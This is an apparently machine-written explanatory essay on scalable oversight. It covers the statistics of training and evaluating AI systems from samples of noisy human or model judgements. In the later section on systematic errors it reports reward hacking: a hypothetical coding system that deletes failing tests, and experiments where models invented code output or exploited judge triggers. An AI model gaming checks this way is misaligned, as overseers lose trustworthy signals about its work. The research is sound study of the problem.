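# Training AI systems on a sample of noisy judgements: cost, speed and accuracy in scalable oversight

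## What it means to oversee a system from a sample

Developers train many AI systems on judgements. A person or another model judges whether an output is good, or which of two outputs is better, and training makes the favoured kind of output more likely. A system in training may produce millions of outputs, and judging one carefully can take minutes or hours, so most are never judged. Scalable oversight is the study of how to train such a system well despite this.

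*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described the problem as "how to ensure safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function". An objective function is the rule that scores how good the system's behaviour is. The paper considers a designer who knows the right rule, or can at least consult it, for example by asking a person about a given situation, but finds it impractical to do so often. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers care about something like how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours inspecting every training example, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or the floor shows any dirt. These signals miss some mistakes. If the robot throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers,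 for example, the floor still shows no dirt.

A target judgement is the judgement the overseer would endorse given ample time, expertise and help. The verdict after a few hours' inspection is an example. An error is a difference between a real judgement and the target judgement.

The term "scalable oversight" has broadened since 2016. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes it as correctly rewarding desired behaviour even where people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. In these newer definitions the overseer mainly lacks ability, whereas the cleaning robot's overseer lacks time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers both problems, since it describes human supervision that may be scarce, limited or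 less capable than the system it supervises.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people neglect the shortage of time for review. The central case, in his view, is a system that takes very many actions, each of which humans could understand if they spent long enough on it. Scalable oversight then means better oversight for the same cost, or the same oversight for less. A project has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a bad action can be before reviewers miss it. When an AI changes a codebase, for example, a reviewer can read the new code, the tests and the record of what the AI did, and work out whether the change introduces a vulnerability, but cannot do this for every change in a long training run. Shlegeris grants that the distinction between a quantitative and a qualitative problem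 breaks down for actions so subtle that reviewing one would use up the project's whole budget.

His framing suits the question of sampling better than the newer definitions do, because it treats the number of judgements and the quality of each one as a trade-off for the developer. He points out that if large models learn more from each judgement, the best plan may be to buy far fewer judgements than developers buy today and pay far more for each.

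### The training loop

The standard procedure for training language models this way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between pairs of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the verdict on outputs nobody judged. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), using the reward model's predictions as the reward.

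In the offline version, all the judging happens before reinforcement learning starts, while in the online version judging and training alternate in a loop. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran such a loop at Google DeepMind on a language model with nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each of 64 prompts, the model writes sixteen responses. In the plain online version, the judge sees two of them, chosen at random, and picks one. The 64 verdicts update the reward model, which then scores all sixteen responses to each prompt. The language model shifts towards the best and away from the worst, first on the same prompts and then on 64 new ones without the judge.

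The judged fraction, meaning the share of outputs that receive a judgement, is one in eight on the judged prompts and one in sixteen over the whole turn. (The judge here was itself a model, which Google had fitted to real human choices, so the results may not carry over to people unchanged.)

Each update is a gradient step, which moves every parameter a little way in the direction that improves the score. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the score changes as that parameter rises. The exact gradient would be an average over everything the system might produce, which nobody can compute. Training algorithms therefore estimate it from a small random batch, take a step, draw a new batch and repeat. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and most methods in use are refinements of it.

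A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a system answers questions and either cites a source or does not, at first with equal probability. Let the reward model have one parameter, *w*, the bonus it gives for a citation, with a starting value of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual rule for turning scores into choices, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the answer with the citation is

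*p* = e^*w* / (e^*w* + 1),

which is 0.5 at the start. A judge compares two answers and prefers the one with the citation. The gradient of the logarithm of *p* is 1 − *p*, here 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the bonus rises to 0.5. A second judge agrees. By now *p* is 0.62, the gradient is 0.38, and *w* reaches 0.88, at which point the reward model predicts that citations win 71% of the time.

Asghari and colleagues weight each of the system's training steps by the predicted probability of winning minus one half, which is 0.21 here. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of citing, one such step, applied to both answers in the pair, raises the probability of citing from 50% to about 55%. The saving comes from the fact that the system needs no judge for this step and can repeat it on any number of new questions.

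If a third judge, tired or careless, then prefers the answer without the citation, the gradient is −0.71 and *w* falls to 0.17. This one wrong verdict undoes most of the effect of the two right ones. Smaller steps would reduce the effect of a wrong verdict, but training would need more of them.

Some methods skip the reward model and use the verdicts directly to estimate how the system should change. The reward model and the direct estimate are both learned signals, which training extracts from the judgements. Asghari and colleagues tried versions of their loop without a reward model and could not make them competitive.

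### From semi-supervised learning to human preferences

In 2016 Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, wrote an informal essay on what he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-authored, draws heavily on the essay in its discussion of oversight. The set-up is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at the task), while its final grade still depends on the reward from all of them.

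The two main variants differ in how the episodes with a visible reward are chosen. In the random variant, they are chosen by chance. In the active variant, the system requests the reward on the episodes that would teach it most. Amodei and colleagues thought the active variant more interesting. Their baseline was to ignore the unlabelled episodes and learn only from the rest, which they expected to be very slow. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

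"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly suggested training a reward model, which predicts the reward. It also raised the hope that a system would discover proxies that are easier to obtain and learn when to trust them. A cleaning robot might find that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that looking for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well. Sparse but reliable evaluation might even encourage openness, since hiding a mess under the rug would make the proxy less reliable, and the robot depends on that proxy for most of its feedback. As a first experiment, the paper proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether learning slowed down.

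Robotics researchers took up the term early. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* begins with the problem that a robot in the real world often can't measure its reward, because the reward may depend on the unknown positions of objects or the user's emotional state.

Christiano later wrote that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy (the system in training), then training has to use the overseer less than a tenth as often as it runs the policy. More generally, if one output costs *c*, one judgement costs *k* times as much, and a fraction *f* of outputs is judged, then the average cost per output is *c*(1 + *fk*). Oversight costs less than running the system only while *f* is below 1/*k*. If a human judgement costs a thousand times as much as an output, the limit is one output in a thousand.

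Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested the idea with human judges in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Three processes ran at the same time. The system acted in a simulated world and learned to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. Software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the system's recent behaviour and sent them to a person, who preferred one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model learned to predict these choices. The fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, to allow for people making mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better.

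The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari games. Each has a true score, which the experimenters hid from the system and used to grade it. Most of the judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

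On the robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the system close to the performance that ordinary reinforcement learning reached with the true reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the system trained on human feedback beat the comparable system trained on the true score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the system never got past the first level with human judges, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are hard to interpret. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it improved a good deal but fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning, even when the comparisons came from the true score. Each human-feedback result comes from a single run, so the differences between individual games deserve little weight.

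The team also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. In this case, the researchers did the judging themselves.

They then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the rallies were extremely long. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the system learns.

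### Three things called speed

The claim that sampling makes training faster is ambiguous. It could mean that training needs fewer judgements, fewer training steps, or less computation, and a method can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

The 10% experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed would cut the number of judgements tenfold and test whether the number of training episodes stays the same. The 2017 result concerns the number of judgements needed. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a reward model cuts the need for human feedback by roughly three orders of magnitude, but the system still needed a lot of practice. One demonstration in Enduro took about 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play.

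Asghari and colleagues also report needing fewer judgements. Their full method, which also selects the responses to compare, used fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. Part of this saving comes from extra computation, since the method generates sixteen responses to a prompt and has only two of them judged. They describe the same trade-off in an older scheme that periodically stops to gather new judgements and retrain both models from scratch. Stopping more often improves the result for a given number of judgements but requires training more models.

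An oversight process can also deliver its verdicts too late, a problem Shlegeris distinguishes from producing too few verdicts for its budget. Delay especially hurts online training, because the system has changed by the time the verdicts arrive.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a team wants to know the average quality of 10,000 code changes that an AI system wrote, and reviews 200 of them. The verdict on change *i* has three parts:

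*v*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *t*ᵢ is the target judgement, *b*ᵢ is the systematic error, or bias, and *e*ᵢ is the judge noise. The bias is the difference between the average verdict the reviewer would give on that change over many repetitions and the target judgement. The noise is the difference between this one verdict and the reviewer's average.

Even if every verdict is correct, the average of the 200 verdicts can differ from the true average of the 10,000, because the 200 sampled items may happen to be better or worse than the rest. Sampling variance measures how much this average would vary across possible samples. Judge noise is inconsistency in the reviewer's verdicts, such as rejecting on Monday what they would have passed on Friday. Systematic error is a consistent bias, such as passing anything with tidy comments even when it has hidden flaws.

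The careless third judge in the toy case was an example of judge noise. More reviews reduce the effect of this noise and the sampling variance, but not the preference for tidy comments. The same errors affect a gradient step, because the gradient is an average over a batch.

### The argument that a sample is enough

The case for relying on a small judged fraction, written out, needs four premises.

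Premise 1 (representation): The judged outputs represent all the outputs that the system produces.

Premise 2 (averaging): The errors in the judgements average out.

Premise 3 (generalisation): What the system learns from judged outputs carries over to unjudged ones.

Premise 4 (tolerance): No single failure among the unjudged outputs is intolerable.

Training a system on a sample of judgements makes it about as good as training it on target judgements of every output would, and the overseer can tolerate its remaining failures.

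Whether a sample is representative depends on how the overseer draws it. A random sample is representative on average, but overseers often have reasons to sample in other ways. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a protocol in which a cheap auditor flags suspicious answers, and a judge reviews every flagged answer plus a random share of the others. Suspicious answers are therefore overrepresented among those judged, and the paper notes that any estimate for the whole population has to correct for this. The premise should therefore be read as allowing such corrections.

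Judge noise averages out by definition, so relying on averaged judgements assumes that the judges' systematic error is absent or small enough to ignore.

Overseeing a system from a sample requires both the reward model and the system to generalise. The reward model has to accurately score outputs that no judge saw, and the system has to behave well on prompts that never came up in training. Each gradient step also changes the system, so its outputs soon differ in kind from those the reward model was trained on.

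Tolerance for errors differs from the rest because good average performance does not imply it. AISI makes this point about online training, which can bound the average error but still allow individual errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a structured case that a system trained by having AI models argue against each other would be safe to deploy. Three of its four main claims concern how good the system is at debate, whether that skill implies honesty, and whether the honesty lasts through deployment. The fourth is that the deployment setting can tolerate some errors, which judging the system's outputs cannot establish because it depends on the setting.

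## How much noise a sample of judgements leaves

In the code-review example, a reviewer judged 200 of the 10,000 changes. Suppose for now that every verdict is correct and that 80% of the changes are good. The reviewer will rarely find exactly 160 good changes among the 200. The standard error measures how much the sample's pass rate typically differs from the true rate.

### The standard error

Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let *p* be the true pass rate. One randomly chosen verdict misses *p* by 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and by *p* with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared miss, is therefore

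*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*),

which is 0.16 at a pass rate of 80%. The variances of independent verdicts add up, so the sum of *n* verdicts has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 200 reviews, the standard error is √(0.16/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples land within two standard errors of the true value, so the reviewer could easily report anything from 75% to 85%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many judgements, or 800 reviews to reach 1.4 points and 3,200 to reach 0.7.

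The formula doesn't include the size of the pool. A random sample of 200 gives almost the same precision for a million code changes as for 10,000, so judging only a tiny fraction is not a weakness in itself. Pool size matters only when the sample is a large share of the pool. Drawing *n* outputs without repeats from a pool of *N* multiplies the variance by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). For 200 out of 10,000, this factor is 0.98, which barely changes the standard error. For 200 out of 400, it is about one half, which lowers the standard error to 2.0 points.

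Even then, the correction applies only to questions about those particular outputs. A developer who wants to know how the system will behave next month should ignore it, because for that question the whole pool is only a sample of what the system might produce. Judging the entire pool also does not remove the noise in the judgements.

### Detecting a two-point improvement

Developers often need to compare two versions of a system, which takes far more judgements than estimating a rough average. Suppose a change raises the system's pass rate from 80% to 82%, and the developer judges *n* random outputs from each version to find out whether the change helped.

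The variance of the difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances, here about 2 × 0.16/*n*. (The new version's variance is slightly smaller, which makes little difference.) By the usual convention, the developer counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a bar that chance alone clears 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a real improvement clears the bar. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. So

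0.02 = 2.80 × √(0.32/*n*), and *n* = 0.32 × 2.80²/0.02² ≈ 6,300.

The test needs 6,300 judgements per version, or 12,600 in all. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, estimated that each human comparison took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the test would cost roughly $1,300 to $8,800. Detecting a one-point improvement would take four times as many judgements.

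The developer can reduce the number of judgements it needs by giving both versions the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, and this difference largely cancels when the versions share prompts. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, if the errors are additive, overlapping the prompts as much as possible minimises the variance of the difference between two models. If the verdicts on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, this variance halves and about 3,100 judgements per version are enough.

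### What random flips cost

Now let the judge make mistakes. With flip rate *e*, the judge reverses each correct verdict with probability *e*, whatever the output. A good output passes with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the visible pass rate is

*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

At a flip rate of 20%, a true rate of 80% appears as 68%, and 82% appears as 69.2%. The two-point improvement has shrunk to 1.2 points. In general, the lone *e* cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the true difference shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*. The variance of a verdict is now 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, so

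*n* = 2 × 0.218 × 2.80²/0.012² ≈ 23,700.

Since the difference enters the formula squared, the number of judgements grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

| Flip rate | Visible difference (points) | 1/(1 − 2*e*)² | Judgements per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6,300 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 11,800 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 23,700 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 6.3 | 58,000 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 25 | 240,000 |

The values in the last column grow faster than the rule gives because flips also push the observed pass rate towards 50%, where verdicts vary most. The rule is almost exact for a system whose pass rate is near 50% before any flips. At a flip rate of 50%, the verdicts carry no information, so no sample is large enough.

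Random flips don't cancel out in the pass rate. If 80 of 100 outputs are good and the judge flips 20% of its verdicts, it wrongly fails 16 good outputs and wrongly passes 4 bad ones on average, so the observed pass rate is 12 points too low. A developer who knows the flip rate *e* can estimate the true pass rate *p* from the observed rate *q* with *p* = (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). But the division also magnifies the standard error, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed.

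The same factor appears in training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It bounds the gap between the trained model and the best one available by a multiple of √(*d*/*n*)/(1 − 2*e*), where *d* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of comparisons and *e* the flip rate. Keeping that bound fixed takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many comparisons as it would without flipped labels. The proof assumes a simplified class of models, training data with good coverage and a known flip rate.

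One method corrects for errors in recorded preferences by weighting both the recorded preference and its opposite in each comparison. If 20% of preferences are recorded the wrong way round, the recorded preference gets a weight of 1.33 and its opposite gets −0.33. Over many comparisons, the true preference then gets an average weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the false one gets 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.

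Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how wrong labels affect reward models by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of the two responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a model with two billion, it halved when 33% were wrong. The factor 1 − 2*e* reaches one half at 25%, between these two values. The usual measure, the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were flipped, which a developer could easily overlook.

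The rule assumes that flips affect all outputs equally, but Wu also tested flips concentrated on certain pairs. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. Because these flips followed a pattern, they behave more like systematic error than noise.

### How often judges agree

Developers seldom know the flip rate, since that would require target judgements. They can measure how often two judges agree. If both judges flip independently at rate *e*, they agree when neither flips or both do, so the agreement rate is

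*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which rearranges to 2*A* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*)².

The number of judgements needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2*A* − 1), where *A* is the agreement rate. Compared with perfect agreement, a rate of 90% requires 1.25 times as many judgements, 75% requires twice as many, and 60% requires five times as many.

Measured agreement on human preferences is often low. Wu reports 63% agreement between researchers and annotators in HH-RLHF, and the 50 people in Wu's own study agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If all the disagreement were random flips, the factors would be 3.8 and 8.2. Some of the disagreement surely comes from lasting differences in taste or standards, which more judgements from the same person would not remove.

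Asking the same person twice comes closer to measuring judge noise alone. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the changed answers may be ties rather than reversals. The figures are rough with only ten people, but the researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests because of them.

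People also rarely notice when their choice has been swapped. Wu sometimes showed participants the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps.

Judges who disagree about single items can still agree about averages. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators score the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the systems identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average tau on single documents was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. It rose to 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents that two raters shared. The English–Chinese raters scored about 90 documents as a group, compared with 25 or 26 for each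 English–German group, so averaging over more documents may explain part of the higher English–Chinese figure.

A single agreement rate can be badly misleading for a judging model. If 80% of outputs are good, a model that passes everything agrees with people on 80% of them, even though its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judging model by two rates: sensitivity (the share of correct responses it marks correct) and specificity (the share of incorrect responses it marks incorrect). The same algebra as before shows that, in the model's verdicts, a true difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the model that passes everything, this factor is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

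*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated the sensitivity and specificity of judging models by comparing their verdicts with human labels on a random 10% of the data. Both rates varied a good deal between models. Qwen3-235B, for example, had moderate sensitivity and low specificity. Uncorrected verdicts from GPT-4o-mini overstated how often people preferred Claude 4 Opus. The standard correction, which inverts the formula for the visible rate, removes this bias in principle but gave intervals so wide that they were mostly uninformative. Methods that combine the model's verdicts with the human ones more efficiently did better.

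### One judgement per output, or several

A developer who worries about noise can judge each output several times and average the verdicts. This reduces the judge noise on that output but reveals nothing about the outputs that nobody has looked at. With *n* outputs and *m* judgements of each, the variance of the mean is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*),

where *B* is the between-output variance, meaning the spread of the judge's average verdicts across outputs, and *W* is the judge noise. At a flip rate of 20%, the average verdict is 0.8 on a good output and 0.2 on a bad one. This gives *B* = 0.6² × 0.16 = 0.058 and *W* = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Together they make up the 0.218 from before.

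For a fixed number of judgements *nm*, the second term stays the same however the developer divides them, and the first is smallest when *n* is largest. One judgement per output is therefore best whenever outputs are free. If an output costs *c* and a judgement *k* times as much, the total cost is *nc*(1 + *km*). For a given budget, the variance is then proportional to (*B* + *W*/*m*)(1 + *km*), which is smallest at

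*m* = √(*W*/(*kB*)).

In the example, the best number of judgements per output, *m*, is 1.67/√*k*, where *k* is the cost of a judgement divided by the cost of an output. When a judgement costs ten times as much as an output, *m* is about 0.5, so the developer should judge each output once. A second judgement is worthwhile only if *k* is below about 1.4.

The advice changes when outputs are expensive. If each output is a long run by a coding agent that costs ten times as much as a judgement, *m* is about 5. To detect the two-point improvement, the developer could judge 9,800 outputs per version five times each, instead of 23,700 outputs once each. This roughly doubles the number of judgements but lowers the total cost by 44%.

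Most evidence from evaluation favours judging more items once over judging fewer items repeatedly. Riley and colleagues simulated thousands of small studies from their translation scores and compared rating each of *n* documents once with rating half as many twice. Single ratings gave more stable rankings, though Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have a different mix of noise. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports a similar choice in an evaluation of AI answers with citations. Each sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the organisers judged only the first so that the budget would cover more topics.

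### When single judgements are best for training

A model that learns from wrong verdicts may do worse than the variance formula suggests. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, studied how to allocate a fixed number of judgements when training a classifier, assuming unjudged examples are free. Their algorithm trains the classifier on the noisy judgements, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the classifier, and trains again with the judgements weighted by reliability. Unlike older methods, it can distinguish reliable workers from unreliable ones even if no two workers judge the same example.

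A proven bound on the classifier's extra error scales with √*r*/(1 − 2*β*) for a fixed total of judgements, where *r* is the number of judgements per example and *β* measures how much error remains after combining them. More judgements per example raise the numerator, since the classifier sees fewer examples, but also lower *β*. For yes-or-no questions and equally good workers, the ratio at 90% worker accuracy is 1.6 with one judgement per example and 1.9 with three, so one is better. At 75% accuracy it is 4.0 with one and 3.3 with three, so three are better. Judging every example once is best when accuracy is above about 82.5%.

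The threshold was much lower in the experiments. In one, simulated workers classified images into ten categories, and only one worker in five was reliable while the rest guessed at random, so about 28% of the judgements were right. Collecting one judgement per image still gave the lowest error with the new algorithm. The same held on ImageNet with simulated workers and on MS-COCO, another image dataset, with real human judgements. With the older standard algorithm, however, going from one judgement per image to five improved the classifier, because that algorithm needs repeated judgements of the same image to estimate each worker's reliability.

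The threshold may be partly due to a loose bound. If the number of examples needed grows only as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², as in the flip-rate rule, a majority vote of three is never worthwhile when outputs are free. The vote raises the factor 1 − 2*e* by at most half, which cuts the number of examples by a factor of at most 2.25, but each example then needs three judgements. At a flip rate of 20%, voting would take about 1.7 times as many judgements in total as judging each example once. The evidence therefore favours single judgements for training, provided the training method still works when judges are unreliable.

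A single judgement per comparison is also common in preference data. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements for each comparison. It kept one at random for training, to imitate typical practice, and used the majority verdict for testing.

Developers can also use more computation on each comparison without repeating it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers comparisons in which the preferred response is the best of *N* candidates. Its theory favours a larger *N* when human judgements are scarce, because each comparison then provides more information. When judgements are easy to obtain, for example because a model makes them, a smaller *N* with more comparisons uses computation better. Where repeated judgements help, they need not be spread evenly across tasks. In *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance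 and Annotation Reliability*, Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2018) sent the most uncertain tasks to the most reliable simulated workers and needed 3,300 judgements, compared with 5,500 when working through the tasks in order.

### When disagreement is part of the answer

This assumes that each output has one target judgement and that departures from it are errors. On questions such as whether a comment is offensive, people disagree for lasting reasons. If a developer wants the model to reflect the whole spread of opinion, one verdict per output isn't enough.

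In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models on five datasets where several people had judged each item. They looked for the smallest total number of judgements that reliably showed which model was closer to the human verdicts. On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 judgements in total, and the smallest total almost always involved more than ten judgements per item. Measures that compare the full distribution of verdicts gained most from repeated judgements of the same item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had also found that whether to add items or judgements per item depends on the measure. With two of its measures, more judgements per item made the test more sensitive, while a third, which counts the items on which each model comes closer to the human verdicts,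 did better with more items.

These simulations treated the judgements of different items as independent, but in practice the same person judges many items and may be strict or lenient on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this. On a dataset of toxic comments, the number of judgements needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, and one judgement per comment was still best. On a dataset of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, telling two models apart by accuracy took 5,000 judgements, with 40 people rating each conversation.

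## Systematic errors that more judgements do not remove

Collecting more judgements does not reduce a judge's bias, such as a tendency to pass any code change with tidy comments. The bias of an estimated pass rate is the average of the judge's biases on all the outputs, so undeserved passes and undeserved fails can cancel out even when the judge is wrong about many individual outputs.

To see how bias and variance combine, split the error of an estimate into two parts. One is the distance from this estimate to the average estimate over many repeated samples, and the other is the distance from that average to the true value. Squaring their sum gives the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the first part does. So

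mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The average of *n* independent judgements with standard deviation σ and bias *b* has a mean squared error of *b*² + σ²/*n*. The two terms are equal at *n* = σ²/*b*², and with more judgements than that, most of the error comes from bias. For a standard deviation of 0.5 (the largest that a yes-or-no verdict can have) and a bias of 0.05, that is 0.25/0.0025 = 100 judgements.

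| Judgements | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 |

The first 75 extra judgements remove about four points of error, and the next 9,900 remove about two. The standard error does not include the systematic error that remains. At 10,000 judgements the standard error is half a point, so the developer reports a range of plus or minus one point around a value that is five points off.

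A bias that is the same for every output does not distort a comparison between outputs. If a reviewer passes 5% too many changes from both versions of a system, the measured difference between the versions is still correct. But if the reviewer favours tidy comments and the new version writes tidier ones than the old, the reviewer will credit it with better code. Training consists of a long series of such comparisons, so the harmful biases are those that depend on something the system can change.

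### Two judges with the same error rate

Suppose a coding system has to deal with failing tests. In 95% of cases it tries to fix the code, and 70% of these fixes are correct. In the other 5% it deletes the failing test, which is never acceptable. One judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of outputs. A second judge is right about every attempted fix but passes every deleted test, and so is also wrong on 5% of outputs.

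The random judge passes 68% of attempted fixes and 5% of deletions. The blind-spot judge passes 70% of attempted fixes and 100% of deletions. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies the odds of a deletion by *e* raised to the pass rate for deletions minus the pass rate for attempted fixes. With the random judge, deletions fall from 5% of outputs to about 0.01% after ten updates. With the blind-spot judge, they rise from 5% to half of all outputs after ten updates and 95% after twenty. The blind-spot judge is then wrong on about 95% of outputs, although its standards have not changed. More verdicts would make the changes from update to update less noisy, but would not alter the trend.

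Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program judges each answer, for example by running unit tests or comparing it with a stored answer. The usual RLVR algorithms sample several answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

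The team trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers are easy to verify, and then added errors to a correct checker. Each run took up to 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. With the correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

Final accuracy was lower when the checker accepted every answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, reports that training stalled at 64.3% accuracy when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with the correct checker.

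A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to include "python", the models began to write code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured the link between a trigger and correctness by averaging how far the true scores of outputs containing the trigger exceed those of other answers to the same question. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive average tended to produce a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average faded because correct answers earned more reward.

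A lower error rate didn't guarantee better training results. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. The team then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended up worse, especially for the larger model.

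Wrongful rejections were less damaging. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector, and both still improved at arithmetic. All of these errors were artificial, but similar failures happen with real judging models. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which phrases that sound like the start of an argument easily swayed the judge, and 94% of the system's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

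### Biases of individual judges

Reward models often put more weight on an output's length, or on its agreement with the user, than on its factual accuracy. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes much of this to the human judges, who may lack knowledge or resources or have cognitive biases. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well each judge's feedback should match their real preferences. In a test with unreliable judges, the adjustment increased the weight given to factuality.

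Finding such biases is hard without target judgements. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight highly rated reward models. On 7% of comparisons, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 19%, only one to three did. These figures are not error rates for the human labels, because the reward models may share biases.

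Three people then re-examined 160 of the comparisons and explained their choices. Where the reward models and the new annotators all opposed the original label, 64% of cases were plain mistakes. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, only 2% were mistakes. Those disagreements came mainly from different thresholds, different criteria and subjective questions, all of which persist.

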